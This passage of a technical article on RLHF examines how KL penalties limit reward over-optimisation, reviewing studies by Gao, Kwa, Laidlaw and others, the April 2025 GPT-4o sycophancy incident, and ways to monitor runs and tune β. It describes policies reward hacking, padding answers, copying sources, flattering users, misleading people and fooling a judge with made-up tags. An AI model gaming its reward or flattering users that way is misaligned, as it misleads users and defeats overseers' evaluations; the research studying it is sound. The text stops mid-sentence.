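PPO with a reward based only on answer length beat the fine-tuned model in 56% of simulated comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. PPO with a reward model trained on preferences won 58%, 58% and 63%. Each test used 500 prompts, so these differences are too small to be meaningful, and the length-only reward did as well as the learned one. The judges were language models and may have favoured longer answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD but lower win rates (48% and 52%).

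The KL penalty seems to have kept the win rates higher. With the same length reward and β set to zero, the WebGPT and RLCD answers grew even longer, but their win rates dropped to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, because repetitive text is very unlikely under the reference model, so the policy has to add tokens by writing more descriptively. A penalty can therefore produce a tolerable policy from a bad reward, although the RLCD comparison wasn't clean because the run without a penalty also overshot its target length.

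### Copying, false confidence and flattery

Some exploits originate in the labelers' preferences. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policies learned to copy, taking 71% of their sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles directly from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even more.

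Copied sentences are usually true. The team checked 30 summaries from each task and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for their supervised models. But they had not intended to train a model that mostly copies. They explain that checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy, so labelers in a hurry rewarded copying. The reward model may have predicted the labelers' choices well, and the fault was in the choices themselves. A larger β would hardly have been an improvement, since it would have kept the policy closer to the original model, which copied much less but was accurate only 20% of the time.

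False confidence has a similar origin, because labelers who can't tell which answer is right may prefer a persuasive wrong one to a hesitant right one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made people more likely to accept wrong answers to reading questions and programming problems, without making the model better at the tasks. On flattery, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user's mistake to a correct one.

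Flattery and agreement with the user are harder to spot than gibberish or padding. They also add very little KL divergence, because they take only a few ordinary words that the reference model would often have written anyway. Since flattery is already common in the reference model's outputs, it dominates the policy's outputs at a higher β than a rarer exploit with the same score advantage would.

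### How much optimisation is too much

Tracking real quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold standard, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured the gold score during training.

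They also tested best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks one. Their sample for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows what over-optimisation looks like up close. With 10 responses to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to choose from, it picked a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. (With 30,000, it found a passable answer about potholes, so single questions are noisy.)

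Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For PPO, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance, a and b are fitted constants, and the starting policy has a score of zero. The slope of the curve is a − b ln d − b. Setting this to zero gives the peak:

d_peak = exp( a/b − 1 )

The gold score at the peak is b · d_peak. The curve returns to zero when ln d = a/b, or d = e · d_peak. Because the KL distance is d², the policy has lost its entire gain by the time its KL distance is e² (about 7.4) times the peak's. Beyond that, it scores lower than the initial model.

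If x = d/d_peak, the curve is R = R_peak · x(1 − ln x), so its shape does not depend on a or b.

| KL distance, relative to the peak | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |
| 10 | −48% |

Stopping at a quarter of the ideal distance loses 15% of the gain, while going to four times that distance loses 39%. The ideal distance is usually unknown, so it is better to stop too early than too late. The formula can't be right for very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite at zero, but that doesn't affect the comparison much.

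The peak's position depends heavily on the reward model. For PPO, a was nearly the same for every proxy, while b fell steadily as the proxies got larger. Since d_peak depends exponentially on a/b, small changes in b move the peak a long way. For example, with invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the peak is at 55 nats, and reducing b to 0.08 moves it to 245 nats. A KL distance that is safe with one reward model can therefore be far past the peak with a slightly worse one.

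More training data for the reward model also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same data four times did not change the gold score. A 6B policy started out better than the 1.2B one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian reading could explain this, since a larger policy may only provide a better prior, but they tested only two sizes.

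The best-of-n results fit a different curve, d(a − bd), in which the gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL distance. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is a much stronger test than fitting a curve after the fact. Best-of-n also peaked at far smaller KL distances than PPO, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

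These curves may differ from those in real RLHF. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty, though in a separate test, adding one had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold labels also lacked the disagreements and mistakes found in human labels. The gold and proxy models were all versions of GPT-3, so they may share some errors. A policy can exploit a shared error without lowering the gold score, in which case people would notice a problem that the experiment did not detect.

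Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced this rise and fall in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a similar design with noisier labels. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also found it in DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Both studies used a model to judge real quality, as Gao and colleagues did, and neither shows that the logarithmic formula holds for human ratings.

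### From KL distance to β

In the simplified normal case described earlier, the best policy's d is proportional to 1/β, so the table above also shows the effect of changing β. Starting from the ideal coefficient, doubling β keeps 85% of the gain, halving it keeps 61%, and dividing it by 2.7 removes the whole gain. These figures combine two idealised formulas, and most runs stop before they reach the best policy for their β, so the real margin is probably wider. Still, a controller that lowers β by 2% per update would reduce it by a factor of 2.7 in about 50 updates.

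Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of β with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Values of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. They used 0.02 for InstructGPT. These runs needed some KL penalty even though they also mixed in ordinary pre-training text, which pulls the policy back towards normal language.

The two bad results presumably have different causes. At β = 2, the penalty is 100 times the default, and the policy can hardly learn anything. At β = 0, there is no KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. However, the paper doesn't describe the β = 0 responses, and poor ratings alone can't distinguish reward hacking from a collapse. Lin and colleagues' 3B runs, for example, collapsed at low β with the reward falling, whereas exploitation would have raised it.

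The same team tested whether a large β could prevent the loss of other abilities during RLHF. They raised the coefficient as far as 2.0 on a 1.3B model, without mixing in pre-training text. Scores on reading-comprehension tests still didn't recover and the reward dropped a lot, but mixing in pre-training text worked.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how the best β depends on the reward model. They trained the same 13B policy, Tülu 2, against a 13B and a 70B reward model, with β between 0.01 and 0.05, and evaluated it on 11 benchmarks. With the 13B reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β got smaller, and they kept β at 0.05. Performance was less sensitive to lowering β with the 70B reward model, and they used 0.0325.

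Gao and colleagues' curves would predict this, since a larger reward model puts the peak further out. But the scale of the rewards could also explain it. Ivison and colleagues didn't normalise the rewards, and they note that reward models trained in different ways can have very different output ranges. If the 70B model's scores were less spread out, the same β would have been a stronger penalty, and a smaller β would have suited it for that reason alone. Ivison and colleagues say their runs were quite robust to differences in range, but they don't report the spread of the two models' scores, which would settle the question.

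The smallest β gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the policy's answers with those of another model, but it did the most damage on the other benchmarks, including a drop in accuracy on school mathematics problems. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so PPO had in effect optimised the policy for the preferences of its judge. Training for longer produced a similar split. Over three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 result kept improving, while mathematics and instruction-following improved and then got worse.

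### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A flawed reward signal has also caused problems in a product that millions of people use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

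Offline evaluations and trials with a small group of users looked good and did not detect the sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release. The user trials had much the same weakness as AlpacaEval 2 in the experiments above, because asking people which model they like won't reveal sycophancy if they like being flattered.

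OpenAI doesn't mention the KL coefficient in its account. Adding a reward signal can change the scale of the total reward, and with it the effective coefficient, but the company published no figures showing whether this happened. No public account seems to trace this failure, or any other in a deployed model, to a KL penalty that was too weak. A stronger penalty might have limited how far the update moved the model, but the new signal would still have rewarded flattery.

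## How well does the KL penalty protect against reward hacking?

The main case for the penalty, as explained earlier, is that it keeps the policy on text that the reward model can score reliably. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formal version of this argument. For any positive number k,

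average error under π ≤ (1/k) [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref( e^(k · error) ) ]

The last term depends only on the errors in the reference model's responses, so during training only a growing KL distance can loosen the bound. If those errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the best choice of k limits the average overrating to s√(2·KL), or about 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats. This limit is loose. In the simplified normal case from earlier, the best policy's score also rises by √(2·KL) times the score's standard deviation, so much of the gain could be error, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the responses improve at all.

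### Does the penalty do more than stop a run early?

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had no measurable effect on the gold score at a given KL distance. They used a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and changed only the weight on the penalty. If the penalty steered the policy away from the reward model's errors, penalised runs should have had higher gold scores than unpenalised runs at the same distance. A stronger penalty did make the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the effect on quality was much the same as stopping the run early.

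The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance, plausibly because it discourages changes that add distance without adding reward. The gold reward did not increase, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold, and the team left it out of their other experiments for that reason. Judging the runs by proxy score would have meant overestimating the penalised ones.

Without a penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. KL behaves like a squared distance when changes are small, so we would expect this if successive updates push in much the same direction. If their directions were random, KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Given the fitted curve from the previous section, quadratic growth means that a run twice as long as the ideal one keeps 61% of the possible gain, and one 2.7 times as long keeps none. With a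 strong enough penalty, the KL distance levels off, so nobody has to choose when to stop training.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. Even their runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained, because PPO's objective limits each update, which slows the growth of the total KL distance from the initial policy. This indirect restraint seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

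Nobody seems to have repeated this test directly. The closest later experiment, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), compared a fixed β with one that fell to a half, a third and so on of its original value in successive rounds. The falling β did notably better than the fixed one, but worse than resetting the reference model to the current policy after each round, even though those two methods have the same optimal policy if each round converges. The path taken during training therefore seems to affect the result, which is hard to explain if the KL penalty acts only as early stopping, unless the runs ended at different distances from the initial policy.

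Rafailov and colleagues found the rise and fall mentioned earlier by testing seven values of β for DPO and two related methods, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. Runs with a loose constraint often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so choosing a β didn't remove the need to stop early. The loss function also mattered, since the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO, a variant of DPO with a quadratic loss.

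A tight constraint also had a drawback, because response length explained more of the variation in the policy's log ratios when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained model relies on the simplest features of the data. This fits the WebGPT result described earlier, where tripling β shortened the answers but most of the remaining reward gain came from length.

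The length-only reward experiments described earlier are the best evidence that a penalty can do more than early stopping, but they didn't compare runs at equal KL distance.

### What a nat does and doesn't measure

KL distance measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's, regardless of whether the difference is harmful. Suppose the reference model begins one response in a thousand with "Certainly!" and the policy begins all of them that way. This change is harmless, but it adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the KL distance. If the policy instead gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of its responses, up from 0.1%, that adds only 0.014 nats, about 500 times less.

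Gao and colleagues likewise note of their own results that some changes to a policy add KL distance without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Raising β doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of change. *ARMOR* (2026) tested penalties on KL distance from the best policy found so far, during the phase of training where over-optimisation sets in, and concluded that at β = 1 the penalty acts uniformly on all deviations.

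The same number of nats also means different things under different methods. For best-of-n sampling the distance has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL distance of 5.9 nats from the reference model, however long the responses are. Best-of-n stays close to the reference model because it can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was. Reinforcement learning builds each change on the last one, and it can increase the KL distance by changing thousands of token probabilities that have little to do with the reward. In the PPO runs of Wang and colleagues, the gold score peaked at a KL distance of 27 nats. Best-of-n would need an n of over a trillion to reach that distance.

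When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL distance, the two methods looked much more alike. So KL distance is useful for comparing runs that use the same method and reward model, but it is not much use as a general measure of risk.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The formal bound at the start of this section requires E_ref( e^(k · error) ) to be finite for some k. If very large overestimates are common enough, this expectation is infinite for every k and the bound gives no guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely in this case.

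"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the proxy reward as real quality plus an error, and assumes that the error has a heavy tail. This means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. Power laws and log-normal distributions have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light one. If quality has a light tail, the proxy reward has a heavy tail too.

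The argument constructs a policy that scores well and is almost identical to the reference model. Choose a very high score t, and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to 1/t, lowering everything else slightly to make room. Each of those responses scores at least t, so the average score rises by about one point or more. The KL cost is at most about

(1/t) · ln( 1 / P(t) )

where P(t) is the reference model's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table compares a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, with a light one, P(t) = e^(−t).

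| Score threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

Using 50/t instead of 1/t raises the average proxy reward by about 50 points or more, and the KL distance still goes to zero. Real quality barely changes, because the average of a light-tailed quantity can't change much when the KL distance is close to zero. The policy can therefore get as much proxy reward as we like while being hardly better than the reference model. This construction works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of whole responses corresponds to some set of token probabilities.

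This proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that PPO would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL distance would more likely both keep growing, and real quality might grow too. They are more pessimistic about capping the KL distance or using a controller to hold it near a target. A finite distance limits how far real quality can rise, but the reward can keep rising if the policy makes its rare exploits more extreme.

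They then examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were roughly normal. So were the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, the team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1% of responses would cost 13.4 nats. The gain in average reward would be about 0.02. (The paper prints 0.026, but its own inputs give 0.019.)

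Neither reward model showed the heavy tail that the argument depends on. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. A bounded reward rules the problem out, which is another reason to clip rewards unless extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses with clipped rewards.

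Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which is puzzling if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, because a weaker penalty should then always help. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β), which splits into one factor for quality and one for error. The policy therefore shifts towards quality just as it would with a perfect reward model.

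Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response. In their example, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but it makes large errors on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to overrated middling responses, so strong optimisation leaves quality at the average. On this account, neither the tails nor the KL penalty explains why RLHF works as well as it does.

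### A chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the idea of a penalty but change how it measures distance. They count a policy as reward hacking if its true reward falls below the reference model's. Their condition on the proxy is that it correlates with the true reward on the reference model's own responses. If the correlation is c, then for any policy that never writes a response the reference model couldn't produce,

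true gain ≥ (1/c) [ proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) χ² ) ]

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference model. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = E[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1

averaged over the policy's responses. It uses the probability ratio itself where KL uses the logarithm. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average and 999 to the chi-squared one.

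The difference matters most for rare exploits. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a trick appears in 1% of responses, scores 3 and is worth 0, but that the ordinary responses now vary in quality and are scored accurately, with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The proxy still looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.96 with true quality. Switching entirely to the trick raises the average score by 1.98. At the strength the theorem recommends, the chi-squared penalty on that switch is 2.96, which outweighs the gain. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 is only 0.23, so the switch still increases the penalized reward.

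The guarantee is weak in practice, though, because chi-squared is always at least e^KL − 1. A policy 10 nats from the reference model has a chi-squared of at least 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the policy's score would have to rise by 21 standard deviations before the formula could rule out a loss of quality. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at the distances that most RLHF runs reach, and the case for a chi-squared penalty rests on experiments. Using the formula to choose the penalty's strength also requires the score's correlation with the true reward, which is unknown.

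Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in RLHF. They used a large reward model in place of the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows the median over five seeds, with each penalty at its best strength.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

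Both penalties prevented severe reward hacking, and the difference between them was small compared with the variation between KL runs. Results with the chi-squared penalty varied less across seeds, which is useful to a team that can do only one run. But the researchers used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, and they didn't compare the penalties with an unpenalised run stopped at its best point. The result is compatible with the early-stopping account.

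In their other tests, the choice of what to penalise mattered more than the choice of divergence. In a simulator of insulin dosing, small changes to each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the doses gave no improvement over the reference policy with either divergence, but penalising changes in the situations the policy reached worked well with both. The two approaches are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but they may differ for language models that act over many turns.

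### A smaller region with the same wrong objective

The follow-up *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a robust-optimisation method on the same correlation condition. Wang and colleagues also start from robust optimisation, but they object to relying on KL penalties at all. A KL penalty is equivalent to maximising the proxy reward within some distance of the reference model. Shrinking that distance limits the harm from optimising the proxy, but the policy still maximises the wrong reward. They call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and argue for correcting the reward instead.

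Distributionally robust optimisation considers a set of plausible rewards near the learned one. The standard version picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy for whichever reward turns out to be right. In practice, their method adds a bonus to the rewards of some sampled responses and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged.

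They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with several methods, none of which used a KL penalty. The table gives each method's results at its best gold score, averaged over five seeds and measured as improvements over the initial policy.

| Method | Gold score | Proxy score | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
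| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Three of these methods have nearly the same KL distance and proxy score, yet their gold scores range from 0.79 to 1.43. This supports the argument that the objective matters as well as the distance. It also shows that robustness isn't enough, since the worst-case-reward method did worse than plain PPO. The regret method's lead may be smaller than it looks, because the team tuned its settings using the stronger reward model, which isn't possible in real RLHF. They also didn't test PPO with a KL penalty, the method they criticise.

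Their method still uses KL distance to widen the set of plausible rewards as the policy moves away from the reference model. It does this because the bound at the start of this section implies that reward errors can grow with that distance.

### Why a crude limit is still useful

A KL penalty doesn't repair the reward, but repairing it requires some knowledge of where it is wrong. Early stopping works only if someone knows when to stop, and nobody can see the gold reward during an ordinary run. With a penalty, an unattended run can settle at a finite distance from the reference policy, and the unpenalised runs of Laidlaw and colleagues show how much that can help.

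Someone still has to choose the penalty's strength, β. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) argues that as the penalty weakens, the optimal policy's true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. A sweep over β would then find a single best value. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, which looks too general, because there can be several turning points if quality rises and falls several times as the score increases. Finding the best value requires measuring true quality, but a team can do this on a few finished models, which is far less work than tracking quality throughout every run.

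The penalty also helps to keep responses fluent and varied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that training without it can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses. The penalty helps because, under the policy that is optimal with it, two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives one of them gets the same reward as a policy that varies between them.

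Gao and colleagues' experiment could not have detected this benefit, because their gold model scores one response at a time. A policy that gives every user the same good answer scores as well as one that gives many different good answers. The finding that the penalty acts like early stopping therefore applies to average quality, and a penalised policy may still be more varied than an unpenalised one at the same KL distance.

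### What a drifting coefficient changes

If the KL penalty only acts like early stopping, a falling β has much the same effect as training for too long. The lower β does no harm if someone stops the run at the KL distance they would have chosen anyway, and any damage can be undone by going back to a saved checkpoint. A falling β is dangerous when people rely on the penalty to limit how far the run goes.

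If the reward model's errors were heavy-tailed, drift in the KL coefficient β would hardly matter, because no positive β would be large enough to prevent reward hacking. The remedy would be to bound the reward. The measurements by Kwa and colleagues give little reason to think that current reward models have heavy-tailed errors, though they tested only two models.

In the chi-squared analysis, the recommended penalty strength is proportional to the spread of the proxy's scores, so a fixed weight becomes wrong whenever that spread changes. This makes drift in the effective coefficient more worrying than drift in β itself. However, a KL penalty with β = 0.05 was already too weak to prevent the trick in the example above, so a further drift to 0.01 would change little there.

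Wang and colleagues argue that the KL coefficient determines how much harm a bad reward can do, and that holding the coefficient steady doesn't improve the reward. That seems right, but it is also the reason to watch for drift, because the less we trust the reward model, the more we depend on the KL penalty to keep the policy near text the reward model can score.

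## How can a failing run be detected and the coefficient kept in range?

The training reward can't reveal reward hacking, because exploits raise it just as real improvements do. Scoring new prompts with the same reward model doesn't help either. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and found that the proxy reward on 256 held-out prompts kept rising while the policy got worse. After one pass through the data, a language model judge preferred the policy's answers to those of the fine-tuned starting model less than 1% of the time. When asked for presentation slides about chips in aerospace, the policy began its answer with "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads".

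Early in a run, the reward is of some use as a measure of quality. Fu and colleagues compared the preference probabilities implied by the scores with the judge's win rates. The two agreed fairly well until the implied probability reached about 80%, or a reward 1.4 points above that of the reference model's responses. Beyond that, a higher reward was a poor indicator of quality. The threshold comes from one setup, but a reward far above it is a good reason to read some samples.

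### What to log

Most of the useful readings cost almost nothing, because the training code already computes their ingredients.

| Reading | How to compute it | What a change can mean |
|---|---|---|
| β | The value in each update | A controller is moving it |
| Effective coefficient | β divided by the standard deviation of the processed rewards on a fixed set of reference responses | The reward scale has changed |
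| KL distance, per response and per token | Average of k1, with negative values kept | Policy drift, longer responses or faulty measurement |
| Response length | Average, and the share of unfinished responses | Padding, or responses that break off early |
| Entropy | Average of −log π per token | Responses are becoming more alike |
| Critic error | Mean squared error divided by the variance of the returns | Above 1, the critic does worse than a constant guess |
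| Clip fraction | Share of tokens with ρ outside the clip range, at each gradient step | Steps are too large; if above zero at the first step, the generation and training software disagree |

None of these readings measures quality, so someone also has to judge samples at fixed intervals. A workable routine is to hold out a few hundred prompts, have the policy answer all of them at every check, and have a judge compare each answer with the reference model's without knowing which is which. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a single 4-point drop could easily be noise, but three in a row are a warning.

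The checks must also be frequent enough to catch a decline before the run collapses. When Fu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on conversations, the win rate fell while the proxy reward rose between about 1,500 and 2,500 training examples. After about 2,600, the reward crashed and the win rate fell to zero. Checking every 250 examples would have given about four readings during the decline, while checking every 2,000 would have given only one, and the next would have come after the crash.

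A language model can do much of the judging. Two members of the team judged 200 pairs themselves, agreeing with each other 78% of the time and with the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, about 75%. All three gave the policy a win rate of around 70%. But the pairs came from runs that used the team's safeguard against hacking, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5-nano would recognise hacked answers. A held-out reward model costs even less to run, but it should be trained from a different base model on different comparisons, or it may share the errors that the policy is exploiting.

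### Telling three failures apart

Suppose three runs look alike at update 300 and have all failed by update 500. (The numbers are invented.) Runs A and B have a fixed β, and run C uses the adaptive controller with a target of 10 nats.

| Reading | All runs, update 300 | Run A, update 500 | Run B, update 500 | Run C, update 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| KL per response (nats) | 10 | 32 | 13 | −2 |
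| Length (tokens) | 180 | 290 | 70 | 150 |
| Critic error | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Proxy reward | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Held-out win rate | 62% | 47% | 31% | 58% |

Run C has a faulty KL measurement, as the negative reading shows. The low readings made the controller cut β at its maximum rate for 200 updates. Quality has barely suffered yet, but almost nothing now keeps the policy near the reference model. A simple test is whether the ratio π_ref/π averages 1 over the sampled tokens, as it should. In the earlier example of a response below the minimum length, the ratio at the affected token is 10. The remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before β fell, freeze β, and fix the mismatch. This fault is worth ruling out first, because a wrong KL reading would also confuse the diagnosis of the other two runs.

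In Run A, the policy is reward hacking. The critic is as accurate as before and the optimiser is still raising the reward, but the judge scores the answers lower. The team should return to the checkpoint with the best held-out score, read samples to find the exploit, and then strengthen the KL penalty or correct the reward.

Run B is a collapse. Suppose the detailed log shows that the critic's error began to climb at update 440 and the reward began to fall at update 460. That order suggests that the critic caused the collapse but doesn't prove it, as was also true of Lin and colleagues' runs. A sensible first attempt at a fix is to go back a few updates and train a new critic, as they did.

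A real run can show both failures in turn, as the 9-billion-parameter run did. Fu and colleagues suggest that the failures are connected because very large rewards make the returns vary more, the critic becomes less accurate, and extreme advantages then cause oversized updates. Their critic losses were steadier when they bounded the reward, which fits this account, though they don't show that the critic's error rose before the crash. They report no such crashes with GRPO, which has no critic, but hacking still occurred. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy fell from about 68% to 52% while its proxy reward rose.

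A rising gradient norm may be another warning sign. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with a language model as judge. The gradient norm rose as the policy began to fool the judge with excess brackets and made-up tags. The signal may be harder to see in PPO, because most PPO code rescales the advantages and their version of GRPO doesn't.

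### Keeping β in range

The effective strength of a fixed β can change only if the scale of the reward changes. To choose β, a team can train policies at several widely spaced values, such as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and compare their held-out quality. Comparing their rewards instead would usually favour the smallest value. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell but the win rate improved. The runs need to be full length because over-optimisation appears late.

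The results of a sweep apply only to the reward model it used. Ackermann and colleagues ran their whole process, including fine-tuning, reward modelling and tuning, three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The policies trained with a KL penalty beat the reference answers 25%, 28% and 39% of the time. Within each repeat, changing the regularisation method moved the win rate by at most 6 points, so the starting policy and reward model mattered more than the regularisation method.

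An adaptive β needs a floor and a ceiling. If a sweep has shown that 0.05 works, a reasonable range might be 0.025 to 0.2. With that floor, β in run C would have stopped falling after about 34 updates, and getting back to 0.05 would have taken 35 updates instead of about 200. The ceiling limits the damage if the penalty has the wrong sign. A β that stays at either limit should trigger an alert. It is acting as a fixed coefficient, so both limits should be values the team would accept for a whole run.

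The standard controller is slow because it responds only to accumulated error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) worked on a similar problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, where simulated robots had to keep a cost below a limit. The usual rule adds up past violations to set the weight on the cost, which makes the cost overshoot and oscillate. They added a term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising. For the KL distance, with e as the amount by which it exceeds the target, the rule becomes

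β = K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (rise in KL since the last update)

where K_P, K_I and K_D are constants to tune and β can't go below zero. Suppose the target is 10 nats and the distance has just risen from 7 to 8. The 2019 controller would still lower β by 2%. With K_P = 0.005 and K_D = 0.02, the current-error term subtracts 0.01 and the rate term adds 0.02, so the penalty starts to tighten before the policy reaches the target.

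PID control reduced overshoot and oscillation in the robotics tasks, but that is only indirect evidence that it would do so for language models. The rate term also reacts to noise. With 32 responses per batch and the sampling error from the earlier example, successive KL estimates typically differ by 1.3 nats even when nothing has changed, which would move β by 0.025. Averaging over several batches reduces this noise but adds delay.

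With a KL budget, the run ends when the KL distance reaches a limit, so β doesn't need precise control. To choose the limit, people or a held-out judge can score saved checkpoints from a pilot run and find where quality peaks. Given the shape of Gao and colleagues' curve, it is better to set the limit too low than too high. Changing the reward model, training method or response length requires a new limit. Any limit does little to prevent exploits that require little KL distance, such as flattery.

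### Resetting the reference model

Instead of changing β, a team can move the point from which the penalty measures distance. With reference resets, the current policy becomes the new reference model after every fixed number of steps. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the previous distribution by exp(r/β), so after k rounds

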